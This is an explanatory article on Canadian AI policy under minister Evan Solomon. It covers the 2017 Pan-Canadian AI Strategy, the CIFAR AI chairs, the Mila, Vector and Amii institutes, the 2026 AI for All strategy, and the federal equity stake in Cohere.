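# Evan Solomon on Canada's AI researchers, research institutes and the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy

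## The 2017 strategy, the three institutes and the minister who inherited them

Evan Solomon is Canada's Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, and the first to hold a cabinet post devoted to AI. A former political broadcaster with CBC and CTV, he won the riding of Toronto Centre for the Liberals in April 2025, and Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed him the next month. He inherited the 2017 Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, under which the federal government pays to recruit and keep AI researchers and supports three national AI institutes: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii (the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute) in Edmonton. In June 2026 the government published a new national strategy, AI for All. All sums below are in Canadian dollars.

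### The strategy of 2017

Canada was the first country to announce a national AI strategy. The strategy allocated $125 million, delivered through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), to connect the country's centres of expertise in Toronto–Waterloo, Montréal and Edmonton, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a news release from the day of the Vector Institute's launch.

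The government created the strategy because it worried that AI researchers would leave Canada. The OECD's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*, an entry in a database of national AI policies, says that Canadian talent and ideas were in demand worldwide, but that Canada would benefit only if the activity stayed in the country. The government therefore directed the money to professors and the graduate students they train.

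CIFAR was a natural choice to run the programme. It is a non-profit, founded in 1982, that brings researchers from different universities together around long-term questions. It started one of Canada's first AI research programmes in 1983, and from 2004 it paid for a small network of neural-network researchers at a time when few other funders were interested. CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a web page from 2018, lists four goals for the new money:

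- more outstanding AI researchers and skilled graduates in Canada
- connected centres of scientific excellence in the three cities
- leadership in thinking about the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI
- a national research community

None of the four mentions companies. The same page lists moving discoveries into the private and public sectors, but only as the last of several results CIFAR expected over five years.

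### Three scientists in three cities

The money went to places that already had strong research groups, and each of the three is closely associated with one scientist.

Geoffrey Hinton, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, helped found the Vector Institute. He is best known for his work on neural networks, programs built from layers of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken as the network learns. In 1986 he and two colleagues showed how useful backpropagation could be for training them. The method passes the error in a network's output back through the layers and adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to the error. Nearly all of today's AI systems learn this way. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

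Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, built the laboratory that grew into Mila. In 2003 he and his colleagues published a language model that learned to represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses got similar lists. In 2014 his group introduced attention, which lets a translation network weigh different parts of the original sentence as it produces each new word. Large language models rely on both ideas. Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that aims to develop safe-by-design AI.

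Richard Sutton, of the University of Alberta and Amii, works on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. In temporal-difference learning, the method he set out in 1988, the system corrects each forecast by comparing it with the next, without waiting for the final outcome. Similarly, a chess player who sees that the position is worse than it looked can immediately revise their judgement of the previous move. Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook together, won the 2024 Turing Award.

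Solomon often mentions all three. In testimony to a House of Commons committee in late 2025, he called them "the three great pioneers" and matched each to an institute (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #20 for Science and Research in the 45th Parliament*). They disagree with one another about how governments should regulate AI. Their presence also seems to have helped somewhat with recruitment. When Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, evaluated its funding of CIFAR, interviewees named the three men among the reasons researchers came to Canada or stayed (ISED, 2022).

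Vector was created in 2017, while Amii began inside the University of Alberta and became a separate body that year, according to the University of Alberta (2021). All three institutes work closely with their local universities. Hugo Larochelle, also a Université de Montréal professor, now holds Bengio's former post as scientific director of Mila. The business news site The Logic lists him among the researchers with newly renewed federal chairs.

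### What a chair is, and how the money reaches a scientist

The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs were the core of the 2017 strategy. ISED's evaluators found that $86.5 million of the $125 million, or 69%, was meant for them. A chair is a research position held by a university professor, who also does a professor's ordinary job. Each chair belongs to one of the three institutes and comes with five years of dedicated funding, according to CIFAR (2025).

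Under the 2018 rules, a university that wanted a chair for one of its professors had its vice-president of research contact CIFAR, which put the university in touch with the right institute. Only an institute can nominate a candidate, and the candidate's research has to fit that institute's priorities. CIFAR then approves or rejects the nomination. The institute doesn't have to be the nearest one. Jeff Clune, for example, teaches at the University of British Columbia and belongs to Vector, in Toronto.

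ISED funds CIFAR through a contribution agreement, CIFAR funds each institute through a funding agreement, and the institute supports the chair, who spends the money on a research group at the university. In the first phase, 93% of the funds went on to the institutes, and CIFAR kept 7% for administration, coordination and a programme on AI and society. The agreements allow four kinds of spending: graduate students, a salary supplement for the professor, administrative costs, and minor hardware and equipment. At the only institute whose books ISED examined, 42% of the spending from January 2019 to March 2021 went to graduate students and 40% to the salary supplement. A chair is therefore partly a pay rise and partly a way to hire students without first winning a grant for them. The pay rise makes sense because the programme has to compete with foreign universities and technology companies.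 A chair is rarely a professor's only support. Of the 51 researchers in the strategy who answered ISED's question, 43 also had money from the federal granting councils.

CIFAR named the first 29 chairs in 2018. By March 2021 there were 105, of whom 55 counted as recruited and 50 as retained, and by 2023–24 there were 129. The number of students and postdoctoral researchers working under the institutes' members rose from 504 to 1,431 in the first phase.

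It is harder to establish whether the chairs kept people in Canada. In the 2022 evaluation, 39 of the 52 chairholders who answered had considered a similar position abroad. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) put the share at 61%. These chairholders had other options and chose Canada, which is the programme's aim, but some would presumably have stayed anyway, and all of them benefit from the money they were judging. The later evaluation also cites figures from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, showing that Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers (the top 0.5%) fell from 10% in 2019, second only to the United States, to 3% in 2022, when it ranked sixth. ISED's explanation is that Canada's research capacity kept growing but other countries' grew faster.

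### The 2021 renewal

In April 2021 the government renewed the strategy with $443.8 million over ten years, a figure that appears in the Government of Canada's *Budget 2021* (2021). Digital Watch's *Canada to renew AI strategy* and later federal documents give the breakdown:

| Purpose | Sum | Period | Recipients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercialization | $185 million | five years | Global Innovation Clusters ($125 million), the three institutes ($60 million) |
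| Academic talent | $162.2 million | ten years | CIFAR |
| CIFAR's wider research and training programmes | $48 million | five years | CIFAR |
| Computing power for AI researchers | $40 million | five years | Digital Research Alliance of Canada |
| AI standards | $8.6 million | five years | Standards Council of Canada |

The Global Innovation Clusters are federally backed industry groups that co-fund projects with companies. ISED's summary, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, lists a combined $208 million over ten years for CIFAR's two lines, slightly less than the sum of the budget figures.

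Spread evenly over their funding periods, the commercialization money comes to $37 million a year and the talent money to about $16 million. The first strategy had promised $25 million a year, nearly all of it for research and training. In practice, though, research funding stayed roughly level, because the first phase started slowly and CIFAR had received an average of only $16.5 million a year for it by 2021. The main change was the addition of a second, larger stream of funding to get AI into businesses.

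For the institutes this meant a second federal contract. Their research money still came through CIFAR, but the commercialization money came directly from ISED, up to $20 million for each institute over the five years to March 2026. It paid for training courses, project advice and help building early versions of products, all in work with companies. By 2024–25 the institutes were training about 37,000 people a year, and small and medium-sized firms wanted more help than the institutes could supply. Roughly half of the institutes' revenue now comes from outside the federal government, from provinces, industry partners and fees.

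None of this was Solomon's doing. Murad Hemmadi, a reporter at The Logic, drew the contrast two years before Solomon took office, writing in *CIFAR names 8 new research chairs under renewed Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* that the original edition had "focused solely on recruiting researchers" (Hemmadi, 2023). "Solely" is a little strong, given CIFAR's list of expected results. François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister who launched the second phase in June 2022, said it aimed to join research talent to commercialization and adoption (Government of Canada, 2022). Businesses had already been asking for more of this. In Research Money's *As federal budget doubles down on AI funding, industry leaders hope for greater commercialization*, a report on the 2021 budget, one executive complained that Canadian companies were raising their money abroad and that the value they built was leaving the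 country. Solomon later made a version of the same argument when he said Canada must not be a "farm team" for other economies.

Solomon also inherited a deadline from the Trudeau government, as the institutes' commercialization funding was due to end in March 2026, within a year of his appointment. CIFAR's talent funding runs to 2031. The government's 2024 Fall Economic Statement had added $24 million for the institutes over three years from 2025–26, so their funding would continue at a lower level.

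### Solomon's term so far

The main dates up to the new strategy are these:

- **May 2025.** Solomon becomes minister.
- **24 September 2025.** At ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal, he announces a task force and promises a "refreshed" national strategy before the end of the year.
- **26 September 2025.** He names the members and gives them 30 days to make proposals. Hemmadi (2025), in *Debow, Pichette and Pineau are among the tech leaders who will help*, lists 26 people, among them Joelle Pineau of the AI company Cohere, Sam Ramadori of LawZero and Garth Gibson, a former head of Vector. (Solomon later told the Commons committee that there were 28.)
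- **November 2025.** The federal budget has $1.7 billion to bring 1,000 leading researchers to Canada and to widen the routes for skilled workers in AI, quantum and other emerging technologies. It does not have the funding that the institutes had asked for, as paNOW reported.
- **4 June 2026.** The government publishes AI for All, which has six pillars and includes more AI chairs.

Solomon has described the new strategy as early, but accounts differ on how early. BetaKit's *Canada will update AI strategy a year ahead of schedule* (2025) reports that he told the Montréal conference the update had been due at the end of 2026 and promised it for 2025. Global News' *Ottawa planning ‘refreshed’ AI strategy, minister says* (2025) quotes him as saying "almost two years ahead of schedule" on the same day, but gives no due date. He repeated the phrase before the Commons committee, although by then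 he was promising the strategy for "the new year". That would put the original deadline around the end of 2027, a date he did not mention. AI for All came out about seven months before the end of 2026, but five months after the end of 2025, by which he had promised it.

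## Solomon's case: research strength must become Canadian companies

Solomon thinks Canada has been good at producing AI researchers and bad at keeping the companies that grow out of their work. He has made the case in pieces, mostly in speeches, interviews and committee hearings between June 2025 and November 2026. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Canadians pioneered modern AI. "Our academic and frontier research created AI," he told Guly, in *Universities ‘absolutely vital’ to Canada's AI strategy, minister says*, an interview from late 2025.
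2. Canada could lose that lead. In the same interview he said leadership "is not a birthright; you've got to fight for it". Other major economies now offer the same people faster immigration, higher pay, more compute and more capital, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the full text of AI for All.
3. Graduates and founders leave if they can't find capital, customers and compute at home. In July 2026 he said his consultations had kept turning up the same complaint: "I can't get investment here, I have to go to the US" (BetaKit's *Q&A* from that month has the full interview).
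4. When they leave, Canada loses much of the return on what it spent. Canada plants the seed and grows the plant, he said in November 2026 in another BetaKit *Q&A*, and then "someone else harvests it and we lose the IP and the company headquarters".
5. Canada must therefore become "a headquarters nation", as he put it in late 2025, and stop being "a farm team for other economies", as he told the Commons science committee on 2 February 2026.

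The first step is overstated. AI for All makes the more modest claim that Canada "helped invent modern AI", which is enough for the rest of the argument. The institutes themselves offer some support for the third step. Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, said in *Canadian AI at a “hinge moment of history”* (2025), Amii's account of a public conversation with Solomon, that an Amii graduate or another Canadian is probably leading the AI work at any major company you pick. He was partly boasting, but he also worried that more such people would go abroad unless Canadian startups could find money and buyers at home.

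I expect most of the disagreement to be about the fourth step. A company can move its headquarters to California but keep a large laboratory in Toronto, and Canada then keeps many of the jobs. Solomon accepts this, and said in the November interview that it was "great" if a company still invested, hired and did business in Canada. His complaint is mainly about who owns the intellectual property and where the decisions are made. In committee he defined sovereignty as the capacity to choose where to build, where to scale "and where value stays", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #22 for Science and Research in the 45th Parliament*.

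### What AI for All keeps and what it adds

Solomon has not presented his plan as a break with the 2017 strategy. He told Guly that "our pan-Canadian AI strategy" plays a major role in supporting research, as if it were one working part of a larger plan. AI for All never mentions the 2017 strategy by name, but it keeps the main parts:

| | 2017 strategy, as renewed in 2021 | AI for All |
| --- | --- | --- |
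| Researchers | Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | Chairs rise from 130 to nearly 200 |
| Institutes | Research, then commercialization as well | Both, plus public AI training and support for founders |
| Compute | Computing power for researchers | A public supercomputer, large data centres, bigger subsidies for smaller firms |
| Business adoption | Projects with companies through the clusters and institutes | A target of 60% of businesses using AI by 2034, up from 12% |
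| Ownership | No equity stakes | Federal stakes in some AI companies |

In July 2026, Solomon drew a distinction that helps explain the additions. He described a "vertical axis", the 150,000 people who work in AI itself, and a "horizontal axis", the use of AI in manufacturing, farming, health care and other sectors. He was describing the economy, not comparing the two strategies, but the terms fit them fairly well. The 2017 strategy funded a small, very skilled part of the vertical axis. AI for All funds both axes, and most of its headline targets concern the horizontal one.

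AI for All keeps and expands the older strategy's chairs and institutes but changes its order of priorities. Research used to be the purpose of the programme and is now one of several inputs. Talent comes in the fourth of six pillars, after compute and data, and the government writes that "adoption will drive AI's benefits for Canadians". The institutes "must convert more of their scientific breakthroughs into homegrown companies". The 2021 renewal had already moved in this direction, so Solomon isn't solely responsible for the shift, though equity stakes are the clearest new element.

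### Capital, customers and compute

The government has a measure for each of the three things that Solomon says founders lack.

It promised a $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund to provide capital. A growing startup usually needs a lead investor, who negotiates the price of a funding round and puts in enough money that others follow. If the only willing leads are American, the founder has a reason to move closer to them. The fund could lend money or buy shares, and Solomon suggested in July that the government itself could act as lead. *AI minister says Ottawa considering taking the lead on AI investment rounds* (Cole, 2026) reported that the idea was still under consideration.

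The fund is the least advanced of the three measures. In July the government was still discussing its structure, and it does not appear to have opened the fund by early December 2026. *Ottawa moves to strengthen venture and growth capital investment in Canada* (Kervin, 2026) reported that in October the government put $675 million toward later-stage companies to help more of them grow and remain in Canada. That amount doesn't match the fund's, so this may well be separate money.

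The government has moved faster on tax. AI for All promised to explore, by the 2026 budget, ways to get people who had made money from technology companies to invest it in new AI startups. The budget then included an incentive modelled on an American rule that exempts gains on some small-company shares from tax. This should make Canada more attractive to founders and early investors, who compare their after-tax payout with what they would get in the United States.

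To provide customers, the government wants to become a "strategic anchor customer", a large early buyer whose orders help a company find others. *Ottawa will spend big to back Canadian AI, Solomon says* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that in his first speech as minister, in June 2025, Solomon said winning government work would leave startups "validated" in the eyes of investors abroad. A founder with a federal contract has revenue and a reference to show foreign buyers, and so has less need to move to the United States for customers. This is probably the cheapest of the three measures, because the government has to buy software anyway. It is also the hardest to check, because AI for All sets no target for how much Ottawa will buy from Canadian AI firms.

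The government has delivered most on compute. The AI Compute Access Fund pays part of small and medium-sized companies' cloud computing costs for AI. It opened with $300 million in 2025, and AI for All added $700 million. On 26 November 2026, Solomon announced that the fund would cover 80% of eligible costs from Canadian-owned providers, up from 67%, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access Fund* (2026). It covers up to 50% for other providers.

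A startup with a $1 million bill now pays $200,000 if its provider is Canadian-owned and $500,000 if it isn't. A Canadian provider can therefore charge up to two and a half times a foreign competitor's price before the startup would save money by switching. At the old rate, the limit was about one and a half times. This gives startups a strong reason to buy compute from a Canadian company, but a weaker one to stay in Canada themselves. Applicants must have Canadian incorporation, fewer than 500 employees and either revenue or a first large round of venture capital, but the conditions BetaKit lists do not include a promise to stay.

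The same announcement brought more than $52 million for 45 companies. Including an earlier group in May, the fund had committed about $118 million, roughly 12% of its $1 billion, to 89 companies. Solomon told the Commons committee that over 1,000 companies had applied when the fund opened, so fewer than one in ten had received anything. The last call for proposals had closed in July 2025, some sixteen months earlier, a long wait for a young company. In July 2026, Solomon admitted that demand had been "a firehose" and the checks had been slow, and said the department had to process applications faster. The new round is for health and life sciences projects.

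The 2026 budget pledged 500 megawatts of sovereign compute capacity, partly because larger buyers were crowding out smaller startups, according to BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026). AI for All cites an estimate that Canada's commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts by 2030, eleven times the pledged capacity.

### Cohere

Solomon's main example is Cohere, which has received all three kinds of help. The Toronto company, founded in 2019, builds large language models for businesses and governments.

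In March 2025, before Solomon took office, the government finalized up to $240 million for a $725 million Cohere computing project, according to a Government of Canada (2025) news release. Cohere was to buy computing capacity at a data centre that the American firm CoreWeave was building in Canada. Michael Cooper, a Conservative MP, later asked Solomon in committee whether the government had known that the money would go "straight into the pockets of a U.S.-based company", according to openparliament.ca. Solomon answered that he was proud of the investment and that only four countries had companies of this kind. His answer defended the choice of Cohere but did not address where the money would go.

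The government then became a prospective customer. *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2025) announced that the government had signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere in August 2025 on AI services inside government. In February 2026 another Conservative, Tony Baldinelli, asked whether there would be an open procurement process. Solomon said Cohere was going through "the exact, proper channels". Baldinelli asked again whether the government had legally engaged the company, but the chair called time before Solomon could reply.

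Capital followed on 29 October 2026, when Carney announced an equity investment of up to $1.6 billion. Solomon's message to founders was that "you should not have to leave Canada to build a company" that succeeds worldwide. In return, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere will:

- keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters
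- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- put $1.7 billion or more into new Canadian computing capacity by the same year
- invest in Canadian research partnerships and create openings for students and recent graduates
- keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute

The government will pay in stages and Cohere will report regularly on its progress.

Cohere's headquarters are Canadian, but its ownership is international. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports that it has more than 60 investors, among them the American chipmaker NVIDIA, Germany's Schwarz Group and the investment arm of Bell. At the end of October, it was also in the final steps of acquiring the German company Aleph Alpha, according to BetaKit's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026). Solomon had praised that merger in April, and The Wire Report quoted him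 in its headline, *‘It fits our sovereignty’* (2026). His support for the merger is consistent with his argument if a company's headquarters make it Canadian, but less so if its shareholders do.

Trinh puts Cohere's valuation at $36 billion. If Ottawa invests the full $1.6 billion at roughly that price, it will own a little over 4%. That stake is too small for Ottawa to keep the company in Canada by voting its shares, so any power to do so has to come from the terms of the deal. The government has not published those terms, and Solomon told BetaKit in November that taxpayers should not expect to learn much more. Outsiders therefore can't tell what would happen if Cohere broke its promise. The Logic reported in November that the Conservatives have challenged the government to justify the investment. Carney has responded that Ottawa invested on a "commercial basis" alongside private investors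 and that Canadians will share in any gains.

Cohere is good evidence that a Canadian AI company can grow large without moving its headquarters, but weaker evidence for Solomon's measures, because the company was clearly able to attract other investors. *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise to stay Canadian* (Potter, 2026) reports that Ottawa's money is less than a quarter of a funding round that Cohere says could reach $7 billion. In BetaKit's *Canada's AI minister says he's more worried about creating unicorns than monopolies*, Solomon says that how to create "20 more Coheres" keeps him up at night. Ottawa's investment is hard to repeat, though, because the whole Tech Growth Fund would cover less than a third of another one that size.

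### Would founders stay?

In making the government's case, AI for All says that nearly 70% of Canadian-led startups end up with headquarters outside the country. The figure appears in a passage about the Venture Scientist Fund, a US$100 million fund that Mila and the investment firm Inovia Capital launched in January 2026 to turn research into companies. The government gives no source, year or definition for the figure, so it is hard to check.

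The 70% figure counts "Canadian-led" startups, a term that describes who runs a company, wherever it began. It could therefore include both a firm that a Waterloo graduate started in San Francisco and one that left Toronto after five years of federal support. It also covers startups in general, not only those in AI, so I would not take it to mean that 70% of Canadian AI companies move away. If many of these companies were never in Canada, later-stage capital would come too late for them, and the government would do better to reach founders before they leave university or to persuade them to return.

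AI for All concedes that moving south for customers and capital is "often rational" for companies, but the government argues that it can change the conditions that make it so. I find this fairly convincing for capital and compute, where public money can directly change what a founder pays or can raise. It is less convincing for customers, because no subsidy will make the Canadian market as large as the American one. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and 78% of the firms that had not adopted it said they didn't see how it would help. The adoption target therefore also matters for keeping startups, because meeting it would give them more buyers at home. But the target date is 2034, and a founder raising money now can't wait that long.

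Some people are also uneasy about the government picking winners, a concern BetaKit's interviewer raised with Solomon in July. He replied that governments have to be careful with taxpayers' money, while a venture capitalist "can afford to have misses if you have one hit". This is reasonable, but a cautious government will prefer to use the fund for companies that already look safe, and those are the most likely to find private money anyway.

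Other complaints concern missing details and timelines. At the launch, BetaKit counted $2.3 billion in spending but found few details on privacy rules. The government had introduced a privacy bill by July. The gaps in the startup measures have lasted longer. AI for All gives no opening date for the Tech Growth Fund and no schedule for federal purchasing. Solomon replies that the strategy has numerical goals so that Canadians can hold the government to account, and he promised to be transparent about how the government structures its investments. The undisclosed Cohere terms are hard to reconcile with that promise. AI for All also has targets for jobs, adoption and GDP, but none for the share of startups that keep their headquarters in Canada.

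## What the institutes asked for and what they received

AI for All sets a target of nearly 200 Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Amii, Mila, the Vector Institute and CIFAR had been pressing for more chairs since July 2025, when they sent Solomon a joint request for $434 million, two months after his appointment. The government has since promised more for commercialization than they requested. The chairs were the largest item in the request, but the government does not appear to have announced how much it will spend on them.

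### The July 2025 request

The proposal became public through an access to information request by The Logic. It had four parts, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*:

- $186 million to extend the chairs programme to 2036
- $108 million to renew the programmes that help companies adopt and commercialize AI
- $75 million for a fund to invest in companies started by scientists
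- $65 million to administer and run the strategy

For comparison, the 2021 budget gave CIFAR and the institutes about $270 million between them.

The institutes said an "unprecedented global war for AI talent" was under way. Technology companies were offering star scientists huge pay packages, and foreign universities were also recruiting in Canada. The institutes cited professors who had left for Elon Musk's company xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT. They also warned that after March 2026 Canada would "effectively have no instrument in place" for recruiting more AI researchers. Academics often start looking for a new job a year in advance, so Canada could lose hires because of doubts about the programme well before the money ran out.

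The venture fund was the newest idea in the package. The institutes wanted to choose the companies themselves, with advice from a committee of investors, and to buy shares at the earliest stages. Private venture firms could then invest in later rounds. The institutes suggested taking the $75 million from an existing $1 billion federal venture capital programme, which they said mostly backed investors in more mature companies.

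The institutes cited their results to argue for commercialization funding. Since 2021 they had worked with 1,856 firms, which had put in $37 million of their own. Three-quarters of the firms reported productivity gains, savings or other operational benefits. These numbers are probably somewhat high, because they come from CIFAR and the institutes, and the firms were judging help that the government had subsidized.

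### The 2025 budget and the last of the old money

The government did not adopt the proposal in its November 2025 budget. It announced a $1.7 billion plan to recruit researchers in every field from abroad, including $1 billion over 13 years for the federal granting councils, according to the Government of Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a briefing for Solomon. Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, and Marjorie Michel, the health minister, launched the plan that December. Solomon often cites the plan, though it isn't his programme. In February 2026 he told MPs that it would bring "1,000 new scientists and labs" to Canada, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #22 for Science and Research*.

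The plan addresses only part of the institutes' complaint. It could help a Canadian university hire an AI researcher from Boston, but it does nothing directly to keep a professor in Toronto who has an offer from xAI.

On 21 May 2026, at Amii's Upper Bound conference in Edmonton, Solomon announced $24 million for 42 chairs, including Richard Sutton's. BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent* described the announcement as following nearly a year of calls for more support. The money was the last of the $162.2 million that CIFAR had received for academic talent in the 2021 budget, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*. Ten months after the request, Solomon had not committed any new money to the chairs. The institutes' warning about March 2026 was a little too strong, since CIFAR could still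 fund one more group in May.

BetaKit counted 20 new chairs and 22 renewals. *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) lists 20 new appointments, 20 renewals and two "nominations" at Vector, so BetaKit seems to have counted the nominations as renewals. All 20 new appointments went to Amii. Mila had five renewals.

The $24 million averages about $571,000 per chair, or roughly $114,000 a year over the five-year award. At the one institute whose books ISED examined for its 2022 evaluation, 40% of the money went to salary supplements. If that share still holds, a chair adds about $46,000 a year to a professor's salary. This is a good raise by university standards, but a large AI company can easily offer more. The money for students may matter more to someone who wants to run an academic lab.

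### What AI for All promised

Two weeks later, in AI for All, the government promised to increase the number of chairs "from 130 to nearly 200". It also promised $130 million for commercialization at the institutes. Part of that will pay for founders-in-residence, people who build startups on research ideas.

| Request of July 2025 | Result by early December 2026 | Still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
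| $186 million to extend the chairs to 2036 | A promise of nearly 200 chairs | The sum, the timetable and how long the funding will last |
| $108 million for commercialization | $130 million | The period and each institute's share |
| $75 million for a scientist venture fund | A fund by Mila and a private investor, with a US$100 million target | How much it has raised and whether Ottawa will contribute |
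| $65 million for administration and operations | No separate sum in AI for All | Whether the $130 million has to cover these costs |

The $130 million is 20% more than the institutes requested for commercialization alone, but well below the $173 million they requested for commercialization and operations together.

The starting figure of 130 chairs is confusing, because CIFAR counted 143 in May. In December 2025, officials said that "over 120" researchers had become chairs since 2017. AI for All also says the programme has funded "over 150", a cumulative figure that includes people who no longer hold a chair. The 130 looks like a rounded count from before May. ISED counted 129 in 2023–24, and subtracting the new names from 143 leaves a little over 120.

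The May appointments almost certainly count towards the target, because "nearly 200" describes the size of the whole programme. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported funding for roughly 70 more appointments, the difference between 130 and 200. University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* gave the starting point as 143, which leaves at most 57 chairs to fill. The figure of 57 is the better guide to how many researchers the programme will still add.

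At May's average, a five-year round for 200 chairs would cost about $114 million. The $186 million that the institutes wanted would pay for one such round and more than half of another. The government could therefore reach 200 chairs for much less by funding only one round, but it would then face the same renewal problem in the early 2030s.

Elissa Strome, who runs the strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi in May that every current chair had funding until at least March 2027. She said there would be "no gap" if the government extended the programme during the current fiscal year, which ends that month. The November 2026 budget was an obvious place to do it, but among the budget's AI measures, NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada’s technology* (2026) highlighted computing capacity, digital regulation and AI governance. The institutes' older commercialization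 money may also run out in March 2027, because officials described the $24 million top-up from the 2024 Fall Economic Statement as lasting two years from 2025–26, a year less than the period given earlier.

AI for All also has two immigration measures. The government will expand the Global Talent Stream, a fast route to work permits for employers hiring specialized foreign staff, and make permanent residency easier to get for the people Canada recruits. The government has not set a number of places or a processing time. These measures will probably help companies more than the institutes, because companies hire far more engineers than universities hire professors.

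### The Venture Scientist Fund

Mila launched the Venture Scientist Fund with Inovia Capital before the government had decided on the $75 million. The partners hope to back at least 55 startups, with about US$1.8 million for each if they reach their US$100 million target. According to McLauchlan, companies from any of the three institutes will be eligible.

The fund does much of what the institutes proposed, but with private rather than public money. The government praised it at length in AI for All but committed nothing to it. Private investors will expect competitive returns and may be less patient than the public fund the institutes had in mind, but a private fund can start without waiting for a budget.

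### New tasks for Amii and Mila

Solomon has also given two of the institutes national jobs that do not appear in The Logic's account of their request.

Amii's focus is AI literacy. In September 2026, Solomon went to Edmonton to launch the National AI Literacy Initiative, a $13 million programme of free courses for up to one million post-secondary students and more than 50,000 schoolteachers (Friesen, 2026, *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy*). In June the government had planned to train only a little over 3,000 teachers, so it has either become much more ambitious or started counting people who take a short course. The courses can only be an introduction, because the programme will spend about $12 per person if it reaches everyone it is meant for. By contrast, Amii has $9 million from an earlier federal grant to train nearly 5,000 energy workers, or about $1,800 each.

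Amii was a sensible choice for this because it already had a programme for 125,000 students at 25 universities and colleges. Google's charitable arm supported that programme with $5 million, according to University Affairs. In AI for All, the government presented the programme as a platform to expand but didn't mention Google.

Mila's job is open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, modify and usually use for free. On 17 September 2026, Solomon announced that Mila would work on it with Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser. Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive, confirmed that the institute was negotiating federal funding for the work. Solomon would say only that the amount was "in the tens of millions" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file*). The government does not appear to have announced a final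 figure.

Vector does not seem to have a national task of its own. It will share in the $130 million, and Solomon said in June that all three institutes would help with literacy training. Vector may have a smaller role in the new strategy's public programmes, or it may be given a task later.

This kind of money is useful to an institute, but it is tied to specific work. It pays for course designers and software engineers, and won't necessarily help Mila keep a professor who has an offer from MIT.

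The provinces have added large sums. Québec gave Mila $36 million in February 2026 to sustain its research. In July, Alberta committed $50 million to Amii, hoping for shorter medical wait times, new jobs and intellectual property that stays in the province (Kervin, 2026, *Alberta puts $50 million behind Amii's AI research*). If the three institutes split the federal $130 million equally, each would get about $43 million, less than Alberta committed to Amii.

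### Who has come so far

The government announced the first results of the $1.7 billion plan in August 2026. It awarded 64 Eddie Goldenberg Research Chairs, worth $504 million over eight years, and gave universities $37 million to recruit 63 early-career "Emerging Leaders" over the following year, according to the Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat's *Government of Canada announces results for Intake 1* (2026). Riehl (2026) reported in *Canada poaches 64 global scholars in bid to bolster domestic talent pipeline* that 48 of the 64 chairholders are coming from the United States.

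That is quick for a programme launched in December, but nobody in this group of chairs starts until July 2027. University Affairs' *Ottawa announces 64 new research chairs in international talent attraction strategy* lists all 64, and only five of their titles mention AI. All five combine it with another subject, such as electron microscopy or semiconductors. The titles can understate the amount of AI work, since a chair in computational protein design very likely involves a lot of it too. Even so, the plan has so far recruited few people whose main subject is AI.

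The new chairs are also worth much more than the CIFAR chairs the institutes use. They average about $984,000 a year, more than eight times the average CIFAR chair from May. An Emerging Leader award is worth $600,000 over six years, slightly more in total than the average five-year CIFAR chair. The comparison is a bit unfair, because someone moving from another country has to build a lab from nothing, while many CIFAR chairholders already have a lab and other grants. But an established AI professor in Montréal could reasonably wonder why the government pays so much more for newcomers.

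The clearest AI recruiting success is in Edmonton. In 2023 Amii put up $30 million for the University of Alberta to hire 20 researchers, and by May 2026 the university had hired 25, according to the university's *U of A, Amii announce successful $30M recruitment campaign* (2026). Some of these hires are also new CIFAR chairs, so the two totals overlap. The May group includes two people from New York University and one from Florida International University.

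Officials said in December 2025 that the national chairs programme had recruited over 50 leading researchers from abroad since 2017. ISED had already counted 55 recruited chairs by March 2021. Either the officials were using an old number or the programme recruited very few people after that. Such slow recruitment would support the institutes' complaint that they lacked the means to compete.

### Do chairs keep researchers?

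The institutes argued that a bigger programme would give researchers "pause in considering aggressive international offers". Strome argues more broadly that some top researchers turn down Silicon Valley money because they like living in Canada and want to join a strong network of colleagues. Solomon similarly told MPs in February, "We have to keep them here." He said the first way to do that was to attract more people, because scientists bring labs and students with them.

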